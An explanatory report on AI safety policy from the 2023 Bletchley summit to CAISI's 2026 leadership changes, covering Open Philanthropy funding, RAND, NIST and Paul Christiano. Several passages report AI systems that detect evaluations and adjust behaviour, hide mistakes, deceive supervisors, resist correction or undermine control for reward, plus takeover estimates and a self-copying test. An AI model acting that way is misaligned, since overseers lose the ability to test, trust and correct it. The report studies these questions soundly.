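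None of the eight roundtable chairs sat on the taskforce's advisory board or worked for an AI company. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries that officials discussed with the chairs, her group concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control. The group also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development, which was unlikely to suit the companies present.

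One sentence in the summary of Teo's session repeats the annex almost word for word, including "insufficient evidence to rule out". British officials probably brought the wording with them, so it is weak evidence of what the participants thought. In the session on harms to society, chaired by the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake, the group used "existential threat" to describe what existing AI could do to democracy and human rights.

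Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then agreed on the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which does not mention AGI, extinction or existential risk. "Loss of control" became "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The countries recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns.

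| Text | AGI | Extinction or existential risk | Loss of control | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | In notes only | In notes only | One of three groups of risks | One of three groups of risks |
| Annex on future risks | Defined, then set aside | Eleven paragraphs, with heavy hedging | One of eight categories of future risk | Seven paragraphs |
| Roundtable programme | Absent | Absent | One of four risk sessions | One of four risk sessions |
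| Bletchley Declaration | Absent | Absent, but "catastrophic" harm | "Issues of control" | A paragraph, before frontier risks |

The declaration describes milder dangers than the discussion paper and leaves out machines that seek power. It is also less hedged. The British officials had repeatedly noted that experts disagreed about catastrophic risks, but the declaration does not mention the disagreement. Diplomats seem to have settled on a vaguer danger that every government could affirm without qualification.

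Present harms ranked higher in the declaration than in the discussion paper. Before turning to frontier AI, the countries called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of dealing with them. They also added commitments on development and the digital divide that have no equivalent in the discussion paper. But the joint agenda at the end of the declaration covers only frontier risk, so the critics won recognition for their concerns but very little of the follow-up work.

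Britain's emphasis had not changed. In the chair's statement, which other governments did not have to sign, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

### How did the organisers defend themselves?

Clifford blamed the small venue for the limit of 100 guests, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The official introduction gave another reason, that a useful discussion had to be small and focused. To compensate for the limit, ministers and officials held events beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute. The UK government reported that hundreds of people took part in 24 events and that they broadly agreed with its choice of risks. Participants also raised bias, jobs and deepfakes, and some feared that complex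 rules would favour large technology companies.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody outside industry was consulted, but it answers the demand for an "equal seat at the table" less well. Some critics did get into the summit itself. NEN listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, Strait's employer, among the confirmed guests. The second day was more exclusive. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) as participants in that day's session on testing, but no unions or campaign groups.

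The companies benefited from the summit, which gave them seats at its most important session and ended without binding rules. Not every government was content with this. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* quotes Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, comparing the companies' accounts of their safety policies to "school kids marking their own homework".

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had called for a pause in AI development, thought the quarrel between the two camps was starting to "melt away". He told reporters that people worried about existential risk had realised they needed those who warned about immediate harms as allies, DIGITIMES reported.

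### Who chose the scope?

The published documents do not identify who limited the summit to frontier AI or chose misuse and loss of control as its topics, though the timing narrows the possibilities slightly. Sunak's June announcement was about the risks of AI in general, including frontier systems. By early September the summit's objectives referred specifically to frontier AI, and the taskforce announced its advisory board a few days later. The scope therefore narrowed over the summer, while Clifford, Black and Hogarth were all in post.

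Hogarth had published the most alarming views of the three. Clifford was most directly responsible for the summit's content and later stood by it. On a government web page, *What does the future of AI look like?*, Clifford named misuse and loss of control as the two biggest risks. Neither Hogarth nor Clifford had a documented tie to effective altruism. Christiano and Bengio could have given informal advice before September, but their only recorded contribution is their comments on the discussion paper.

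Intelligence agencies may have mattered more than either, at least on misuse. Officials drew on intelligence assessments for their papers, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Cyberattacks and biological weapons were also familiar worries for the security officials on the taskforce's board.

The summit's narrow scope doesn't show who won the argument over the agenda, because it suited nearly everyone involved. Sunak got a subject on which Britain could lead, the companies got a discussion of future models rather than products already on sale, and researchers who feared catastrophe got a hearing from governments. Minutes or emails from that summer might show who proposed the scope and whether anyone in government argued for a wider one.

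## What did Congress object to in NIST's AI safety work?

On 14 December 2023, six weeks after the White House announced the US AI safety institute and before it had a director, the leaders of the House Science Committee sent NIST a letter warning about the quality of the research it seemed ready to fund. The lawmakers never mentioned effective altruism, but the letter followed two months of press stories about Open Philanthropy's money in Washington, and Politico treated it as part of the same story.

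### Who paid for AI staff in Washington?

Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that temporarily places technical experts in government offices. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022.

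Some of the fellows worked in offices central to AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. The House Science Committee also had a fellow, and the Senate Commerce Committee had given its fellow a permanent job.

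Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy goals, and Open Philanthropy had such goals. It also had links to the industry, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on the company's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would promote licences that only the largest companies could easily get.

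Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would mostly burden the largest companies, because smaller ones build less dangerous systems. Whether he is right depends on where a law sets the threshold. A licence required only for the few most expensive models would not affect a start-up, but one required for most language models might put it out of business.

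Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular congressional offices. Bordelon found an August 2022 document that only partly fits this account. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.

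The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes many such arrangements possible by letting a university or non-profit lend an employee to the government while still paying that person's salary and benefits. The government sometimes reimburses the lender. If it doesn't, a private donor may be funding a public official's pay.

Open Philanthropy's grants did not pay for Ben Buchanan's time at the White House, though it is easy to assume they did. Buchanan worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became a technology adviser to President Biden in 2021 and brought Buchanan in to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it every month, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected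 nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

Nobody could say how common either version was. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, saw advantages in the programme but found that the government's personnel office lacked the data to track it, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported.

### What was RAND's part in Biden's AI order?

By 2023 Matheny was running RAND, one of the British taskforce's partners. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that April to study risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. In September Matheny also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee the company.

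Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Its fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to report their activities and safety tests to the government, and required owners of very large computing clusters to disclose those clusters. In December, Politico reported that RAND employees, including the senior information scientist Jeff Alstott, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mostly for this section. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

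Shortly before the order was signed, Matheny told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming executive action. In 2025, however, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if Alstott's team did the work. If Politico's account is right, RAND did much more than publish research for officials to read.

Alstott had also worked in Biden's White House and had been promoting tougher rules for months. In April 2023 he circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND explained that the document was not final. The White House did not adopt licensing, the most far-reaching part of his programme, and the executive order instead required companies to submit reports.

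Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that he had obtained a recording of an internal meeting where some RAND employees voiced concerns about the organisation's AI work. Some worried that RAND had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas. RAND said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis or conclusions.

Bordelon's explanation is compatible with that denial. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often asked for little more than work in a given area. But if one funder pays many think tanks to study the same danger, policymakers will hear about it constantly, even if every researcher reaches an honest conclusion. Experts who doubted the danger told him they were reluctant to publicly criticise such a large funder.

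### What did the House committee's letter say?

On 2 November, the day the Bletchley summit ended, NIST told House Science Committee staff that it intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, according to a spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023). She said NIST had not announced a competition or published a notice of the funding. The committee grew more worried when NIST did not mention the grants at a public meeting on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

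Three days after that briefing, three Republican and three Democratic members wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Lucas and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, signed with the leaders of two subcommittees, Mike Collins and Haley Stevens from research and technology, and Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee from investigations and oversight. The support from both parties made the letter hard to dismiss as an attack on Biden. The members asked for a briefing on how NIST would choose whom to fund, and said they expected the agency to hold AI safety research to the same standards as other federal science.

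The members of Congress had a low opinion of AI safety research. The House Science Committee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* (2023) quotes at length from their letter, in which they wrote that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism. They said researchers could not agree on the field's scope or basic definitions, and complained of groups that "hide behind secrecy" or offer no evidence for their claims. In a footnote, they cited a RAND paper on AI and biological weapons as work that had not gone through academic peer review.

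These objections were serious because NIST specializes in measurement. If a small group of researchers mostly cite one another's unreviewed reports, a mistake can spread because nobody outside the group has to be convinced. A poorly designed test can also make a harmless system look dangerous. For example, a chatbot might explain how a toxin works, but an attacker might have found the same explanation with a search engine. The members thought sound tests could take years to develop and told NIST not to rush.

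The criticism was a little hard on RAND. Its October 2023 paper called the findings preliminary and left AI's practical effect on an attack to later research, according to the abstract on the Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. Much other AI research, including the reports companies publish with new models, also appears without peer review.

The letter did not name the two groups that NIST planned to fund. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* covered it as a dispute about grants and research standards and did not mention effective altruism. Politico made that connection, citing two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company. They said that RAND was one of the intended recipients, and that its links to Open Philanthropy and growing focus on existential risk worried lawmakers and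 staff on the committee. Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was an intended recipient, and Lofgren's declined to comment.

The footnote makes it more likely that the members had RAND in mind. But the claim that they objected to RAND's ties to effective altruism depends on two unnamed people, one of whom worked for a large company with an interest in how the government tested AI. The committee also had a Horizon fellow on its staff, and in June Matheny had advised it to ensure that NIST had enough resources. The committee's published complaints would have applied to any recipient of a grant awarded without competition.

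Rumman Chowdhury, who had been appointed to the British taskforce six weeks earlier, thought Congress was beginning to understand "how much measurement matters". She warned of "AI governance hype", in which people use scientific language to advance a political view of which risks deserve measuring. Effective altruists could reply that her own field, the study of bias and other present harms, also involves choosing what to measure.

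### Did RAND get the grant?

NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. It would not say whether it had told the committee about a partnership with RAND. On 19 December it asked the public for advice on evaluating AI models and on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A Wired article reposted by AIPressRoom said it was unclear whether the request was a response to the letter.

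In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations, a much broader group than two selected partners, to develop methods for testing AI (Federation of American Scientists, *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium*, 2024). That September, NIST announced a grant to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre on AI measurement. The grant came from an established research programme (NIST, 2024) and was worth $6 million, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants. The centre was to support NIST's AI Innovation Lab, a separate part of the agency's AI work.

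No grant to RAND from the safety institute has come to light. The letter may have stopped one, or NIST may never have made a firm commitment. NIST may also have lacked the money. The institute was so short of funds that on 5 January 2024 four senators asked for $10 million to help set it up, MeriTalk reported. Three of them, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, had Horizon fellows in their offices. The fellows may have played a part in the request, but the three senators were also Schumer's main allies on AI and would have been obvious people to make it anyway.

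RAND published a fuller study of biological attacks the same month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with a chatbot's help and plans made with the internet alone. RAND recruited 15 teams of three and asked each to plan an attack in one of four scenarios. Every team could use the internet, and two teams in each scenario also had a chatbot, each a different one.

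This result supported the committee's complaint that fears went beyond the evidence. It also counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy's money determined RAND's findings, because RAND published this reassuring result soon after accepting $10 million from a funder worried about engineered pandemics.

The study was small, though, and could have missed a modest effect. The teams also only made plans, so Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND may have overstated its result in concluding that language models did not increase the risk of an attack. A chatbot might still help someone who gets stuck in a laboratory.

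The models have also improved. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that newer systems could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The committee was right to ask for better evidence in 2023, but the reassuring result of January 2024 does not show how dangerous later models are.

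### What did Ted Cruz add?

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, focused more on who paid the staff than on the quality of their research. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 1 July 2024, he described Moskovitz as a leader of effective altruism who was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz took this claim from a March 2024 New York Post story. That same month, the press also reported that NIST staff objected to Paul Christiano's expected appointment.

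Cruz noted that agencies had so far met every deadline in Biden's order while hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and suspected that outsiders had done some of the work. He asked the Commerce Department to list everyone on loan from other organisations, with their duties and written agreements. Three more agencies received similar requests, all due by 15 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*.

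The request was reasonable, since the government had no reliable count. But Cruz had already concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from inside to suppress competition, and the evidence did not establish this. A foundation had paid for the fellows, and its main donor owned part of Anthropic. That is a conflict of interest, but it does not show that Anthropic directed anyone's work. Cruz also described Christiano in a footnote as head of the AI Safety Institute, when he was its head of AI safety, and objected to his former job at OpenAI without mentioning effective altruism.

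In a September 2024 letter, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in the executive order. He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee a year earlier. This is stronger evidence that Alstott and the White House agreed than that RAND wrote those provisions, since Alstott may have recommended measures the White House already favoured. Cruz also accused RAND of helping the government censor social media, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though Moskovitz and Tuna provided most of its money.

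In November, Cruz wrote to the US Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. The centre told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required.

Horizon has consistently denied having a political agenda. It told the Washington Examiner for *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their host offices decide their work. The newspaper counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A person close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about effective altruism and about restricting chip exports to China, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments or heavy regulation of AI. Horizon's funding was less varied, at least in 2023, when Moskovitz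 and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million.

The Washington Examiner also looked for effects on policy. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. National security hawks also wanted limits on chip exports, so Banks had plenty of reason to propose the bill without Horizon's help.

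Supporters of the fellowships point to the shortage of experts in government. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends Horizon to donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. *Horizon Institute for Public Service* states that fewer than 1% of people with new AI doctorates enter government. It also quotes Cruz himself saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

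Buchanan's case raises the same difficulty as Banks's bill. He helped design Biden's limits on chip exports, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep export controls. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated his views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

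## What is known about the NIST staff objections to Paul Christiano?

In early March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST faced "an internal crisis" over Paul Christiano. According to the story, staff had threatened to resign because they expected him to get a senior job at the new AI Safety Institute. The institute was hardly running. Elizabeth Kelly had become its first director only the month before, and on the day of the story Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set up the institute.

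The story made four claims about what was happening inside NIST, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### What did the sources claim?

The most serious claim was that "staff members and scientists" had threatened to resign. VentureBeat attributed this to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it did not name. It didn't say how many people objected or which part of the agency they worked in, and it quoted no letter. It also didn't say whether the sources worked at NIST, though it may have left that out to protect them. They could have been the objectors themselves, Commerce Department officials, or outsiders with friends at the agency. The report's wording is consistent with either two objectors or fifty, at an agency that employs thousands.

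Only one of the sources made the second claim, that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The source presumably meant that none of the scientists knew. The source did not allege that officials had skipped a step, such as a check for conflicts of interest, which would have made the charge serious. Biden's executive order had also set short deadlines, which gave officials an innocent reason to hurry.

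The third claim was that the appointment came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. VentureBeat did not say who told it this. The claim mattered because the job was non-political, meaning it was not a post that an administration fills with its own supporters. Raimondo announced the appointment herself about six weeks later, on 16 April. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, she said "we've selected these individuals" of Christiano and four colleagues. This shows that she publicly supported the choice, but not whether she overruled anyone at NIST, since cabinet secretaries often announce senior appointments that other people have proposed.

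VentureBeat also reported that NIST employees feared Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". It did not quote any of these employees, even anonymously, so we don't know what they expected him to do. They might have worried that he would choose alarming tests, hire his friends, or neglect bias and other present harms. The report is plausible because Christiano had openly supported effective altruism for years, and scientists who cared about NIST's reputation had reason to be nervous about a second controversy after the House Science Committee criticised its plans for AI safety grants less than three months earlier.

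VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment and printed no reply from any of them. Some people at NIST were probably unhappy about the appointment, but this story doesn't establish how many there were or how close any of them came to leaving.

The story also missed a more ordinary conflict of interest. Christiano, who was about to take a job testing AI companies' models, was then a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This oversight body helps the company's directors balance the interests of stockholders against those of the public, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Jason Matheny of RAND left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the institute, according to a statement from Anthropic quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Giving up the seat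 was the right remedy, but an objection based on the seat would have been much easier to check than one based on Christiano's philosophy.

### What did Divyansh Kaushik think?

The only person who spoke to VentureBeat on the record was Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on emerging technologies and national security at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Either side of the dispute could have cited his comments in its favor.

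Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the specific tasks Biden's order had given NIST, which included work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. He also said, "I totally understand the apprehension NIST scientists would be having". He thought NIST had always done methodical, well-grounded measurement and was now in "uncharted territory" as it tried to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He thought the Commerce Department's leaders should ensure that any appointee followed NIST's methods.

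Kaushik hoped that if the appointment drove out some of NIST's "superstar scientists", Raimondo would weigh that loss and reconsider. He wanted the institute to use the agency's strengths rather than remake its mission. But he wrote on X that hiring someone quickly "should be celebrated not frowned upon", since the order's deadlines required it.

None of this confirms the threats. Kaushik did not work at NIST, and he talked about the apprehension its scientists "would be having" and what Raimondo should do if people quit. His wording suggests he was responding to a situation a reporter had just described to him.

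His praise for Christiano also needs some interpretation, because Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent requires a chemist who can judge the answers and a machine learning expert who can get the best performance from the model. Christiano could fill only the second role, but that was still useful to NIST, which had plenty of scientists but little experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

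### Can anyone measure a danger that has not happened?

Kaushik's remark about hypothetical risks describes a professional disagreement that would have existed without effective altruism. NIST lists "measurement science" and "rigorous traceability" among its core competencies. A measurement is traceable if a documented chain of comparisons connects it to an accepted standard, with a known margin of error at each step. A supermarket scale is trustworthy because an inspector checked it against a weight, a laboratory checked that weight against a more accurate one, and so on up to the national standard.

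Tests for dangerous AI have nothing like this. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model could escape human control by copying itself to another computer. They can set it ten tasks, such as renting a server and moving files to it, and count how many it completes. Another laboratory can repeat that measurement. But nobody can look up how much danger a score of six represents, because nobody has seen the catastrophe that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers have to argue for how dangerous the score is, and people who already expect a catastrophe may find the argument more convincing than others do.

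Testing for present harms is easier in this respect because the harms already exist. If a program screens job applicants, researchers can compare its errors for men and women and check its decisions against what happened to real people, though they may still disagree about what counts as fair.

The argument for testing anyway is that some dangers are too serious to leave untested until they cause harm. Car manufacturers crash-test cars before anyone drives them, and people accept these tests even though the injuries are hypothetical. But manufacturers can compare their dummies with records of many thousands of real accidents. People who test AI for catastrophic abilities hope never to have such records, so their tests will remain harder to validate than most of what NIST does.

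The dispute is narrower than it looks because "hypothetical risk" covers two different things. Biological weapons and chatbots both already exist, so researchers can test whether chatbots help with biological weapons, as RAND did when it compared attack plans made with and without a model. The result may be imprecise, but a measurement scientist would recognise the method. Loss of control is harder to test because it depends on what an AI system would do in circumstances that may not have arisen yet.

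What a test shows also depends on whether the system behaves normally during it. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to suit what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Physical objects don't react to measurement in this way. The point supports both the NIST scientists' supposed doubts about whether such tests measure what they are meant to measure and Christiano's view that governments need people who specialise in the problem.

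Part of the argument is now out of date. By August 2026 METR, the testing organisation that grew out of Christiano's research centre, was publishing the first independent findings about a real incident, OpenAI's hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Researchers can now compare the tests run in 2024 with a break-in that has logs and a victim, though this does not validate those tests.

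### What had Christiano worked on?

Christiano's best-known work is now part of ordinary commercial AI. At OpenAI, he led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. The paper dealt with tasks, such as doing a backflip, where people can recognise a good result but can't easily write a formula for it.

The method has three steps. People watch pairs of short clips of a system attempting the task and choose the better one in each pair. A separate model learns from these choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer. The system then practises, using those predictions as its score. AI companies later did the same with pairs of written answers, which helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots. This version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes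 it as "a foundational technical AI safety technique".

RLHF trains a system to do whatever earns a high score, which is not always what people want. It might learn to score well by hiding its mistakes, for example. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but Christiano later feared that a much more capable system trained for high scores might learn to deceive its supervisors and resist correction.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mostly theoretical research on how to make future AI systems act in people's interests. ARC also started the testing team that became METR. When the NIST story appeared, few people had more experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and he was already advising the British taskforce.

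### What did "50/50 doom" mean?

The story escalated within about a week of VentureBeat's report, when The Daily Beast described a "mutiny" at NIST against "a leading AI doomer" who predicted a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. In April, SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that people had called Christiano a former AI doomer and quoted his answer of "a 50/50 chance" to a podcast question about how likely AI was to end in doom.

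Christiano had used the number, but he had not predicted a 50% chance of extinction. After people misunderstood his comments on the podcast, he published a list of separate estimates in 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out those estimates. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
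| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that people build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from an AI takeover, 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from AI takeover, 9% from extinction without a takeover, 15% from other failures |

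The three rows overlap, so adding them together would count some disasters more than once. A takeover that killed most people, for example, belongs in all three.

The "50/50" figure corresponds to the last row, which covers every way people might permanently ruin their prospects after building powerful AI, including a lasting dystopia run by other people. AI takeover accounts for 22 of its 46 percentage points. Christiano put the chance of most people dying at 20%, and the chance of most people dying because AI had taken over at 11%. The Daily Beast's version was more than four times too high, and even the 11% was for the death of more than half of humanity, not necessarily everyone.

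Christiano didn't claim much precision either. He wrote that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, and that only the 15% for a takeover by AI that people build had much to do with his job. He advised readers against deferring to that number, and especially to the others. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance of such a takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, though he doubted that the question was entirely coherent. He also had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the danger was real and hard to fix or that it wasn't.

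Even the correct numbers are alarming. Christiano's 22% estimate for an AI takeover is about twice Toby Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, although they were estimating different events. Someone at NIST could have read all of Christiano's estimates carefully and still worried that he would interpret an ambiguous test result as a warning. The best protection is to publish the test so that researchers with other expectations can run it themselves.

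Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, 2026). He thought companies might soon automate AI research completely, which could produce superintelligent systems before anyone knew how to control them. He also wrote that recent incidents suggested AI agents might undermine human control to earn reward, which had long been only a theoretical possibility.

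Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk of AI taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed. His estimate may not have risen from 4%, because 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, so someone who believed 4% could have given the same answer. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 2023 list, which measured time from the arrival of powerful AI and not from the present.

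### What job did Christiano get?

Raimondo went ahead with the appointment. Christiano became head of AI safety, one of seven people in the institute's leadership. The U.S. Department of Commerce published a longer version of the April announcement that described each leader's duties. Christiano was to design and run tests of frontier models, "focusing on model evaluations for capabilities of national security concern", and to advise on how to conduct such tests and reduce the risks they revealed.

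This was a fairly narrow job. Its description did not mention existential risk, AGI or loss of control, and it matched the part of Biden's order for which Kaushik had thought Christiano qualified. National security tests are also the closest to NIST's usual methods, because they involve known weapons and existing models. In practice, the job's scope would depend on what Christiano chose to count as a national security concern.

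Raimondo named four other people that day, none of whom had a job centred on dangerous capabilities. Mara Quintero Campbell came from the department's economic development agency to run operations. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies, was to develop the institute's strategy. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, was responsible for contact with civil society. Mark Latonero, who took charge of international work, had helped NIST write its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

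The announcement did not mention any staff objections. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, welcomed the five as people who would "help establish the measurement science" for safe AI. She may have meant to reassure her scientists, but it was also a natural thing for the head of a measurement agency to say. Elham Tabassi, a longtime NIST employee, stayed on as the institute's chief technology officer, so the institute did not immediately lose its most senior NIST scientist over the appointment.

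### How long did he stay?

Despite the reported staff revolt, Christiano was still in government in September 2026, under a president who had cancelled Biden's AI order and whose officials had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board. It described him as a current senior technical adviser to the institute whose government experience spanned two administrations.

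Other accounts of the same news differ on whether Christiano was still a government adviser. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his advisory role in the past tense. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department, which is confusing because CAISI was the department's AI testing centre. The foundation's version is the most reliable because it also described the government work he would have to avoid.

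He had stopped being head of AI safety by then, though it is unclear when. Two undated profiles from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, suggest that he gave up that job before returning to ARC. *Paul Christiano* describes him as a technical adviser at CAISI who "previously ran" ARC. The other profile, which is probably later, describes him as both an adviser and ARC's executive director. Both use the name CAISI, so they date from June 2025 or later.

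People often exaggerate how senior Christiano was. Patel correctly called him the former head of AI safety in a written introduction, but in the interview he introduced him as the former head of the whole institute. Cruz had made the same mistake in 2024. Kelly was the director when Christiano arrived, and the institute's other leaders had their own responsibilities.

Christiano's new seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation created a conflict of interest unrelated to effective altruism, because the foundation controls OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. He agreed to stay out of all government matters related to OpenAI. According to the foundation, he also agreed to stay out of "all model evaluations", including those of other companies' models, although Raimondo had hired him to do model evaluations.

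## How did past ties come to decide who could lead the US institute in 2026?

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, as the US institute was then called. He lasted only a few days. The Washington Post reported that the White House pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, which was fighting the Trump administration in court. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and by early December there was still no word of a permanent director.

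### Why did Burns lose the job?

Two accounts appeared about a day apart. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) on 23 April. The story reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

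According to Hansen's summary for MeriTalk, the Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, later wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Burns had been four days into the job at the time.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but he could have been in his fourth day and still onboarding, since a new director may spend the first week on paperwork. Mitchell originally wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, and the Daily Signal later corrected the story. The Associated Press agreed with the Post in November, reporting that the director "was hired and then fired within days".

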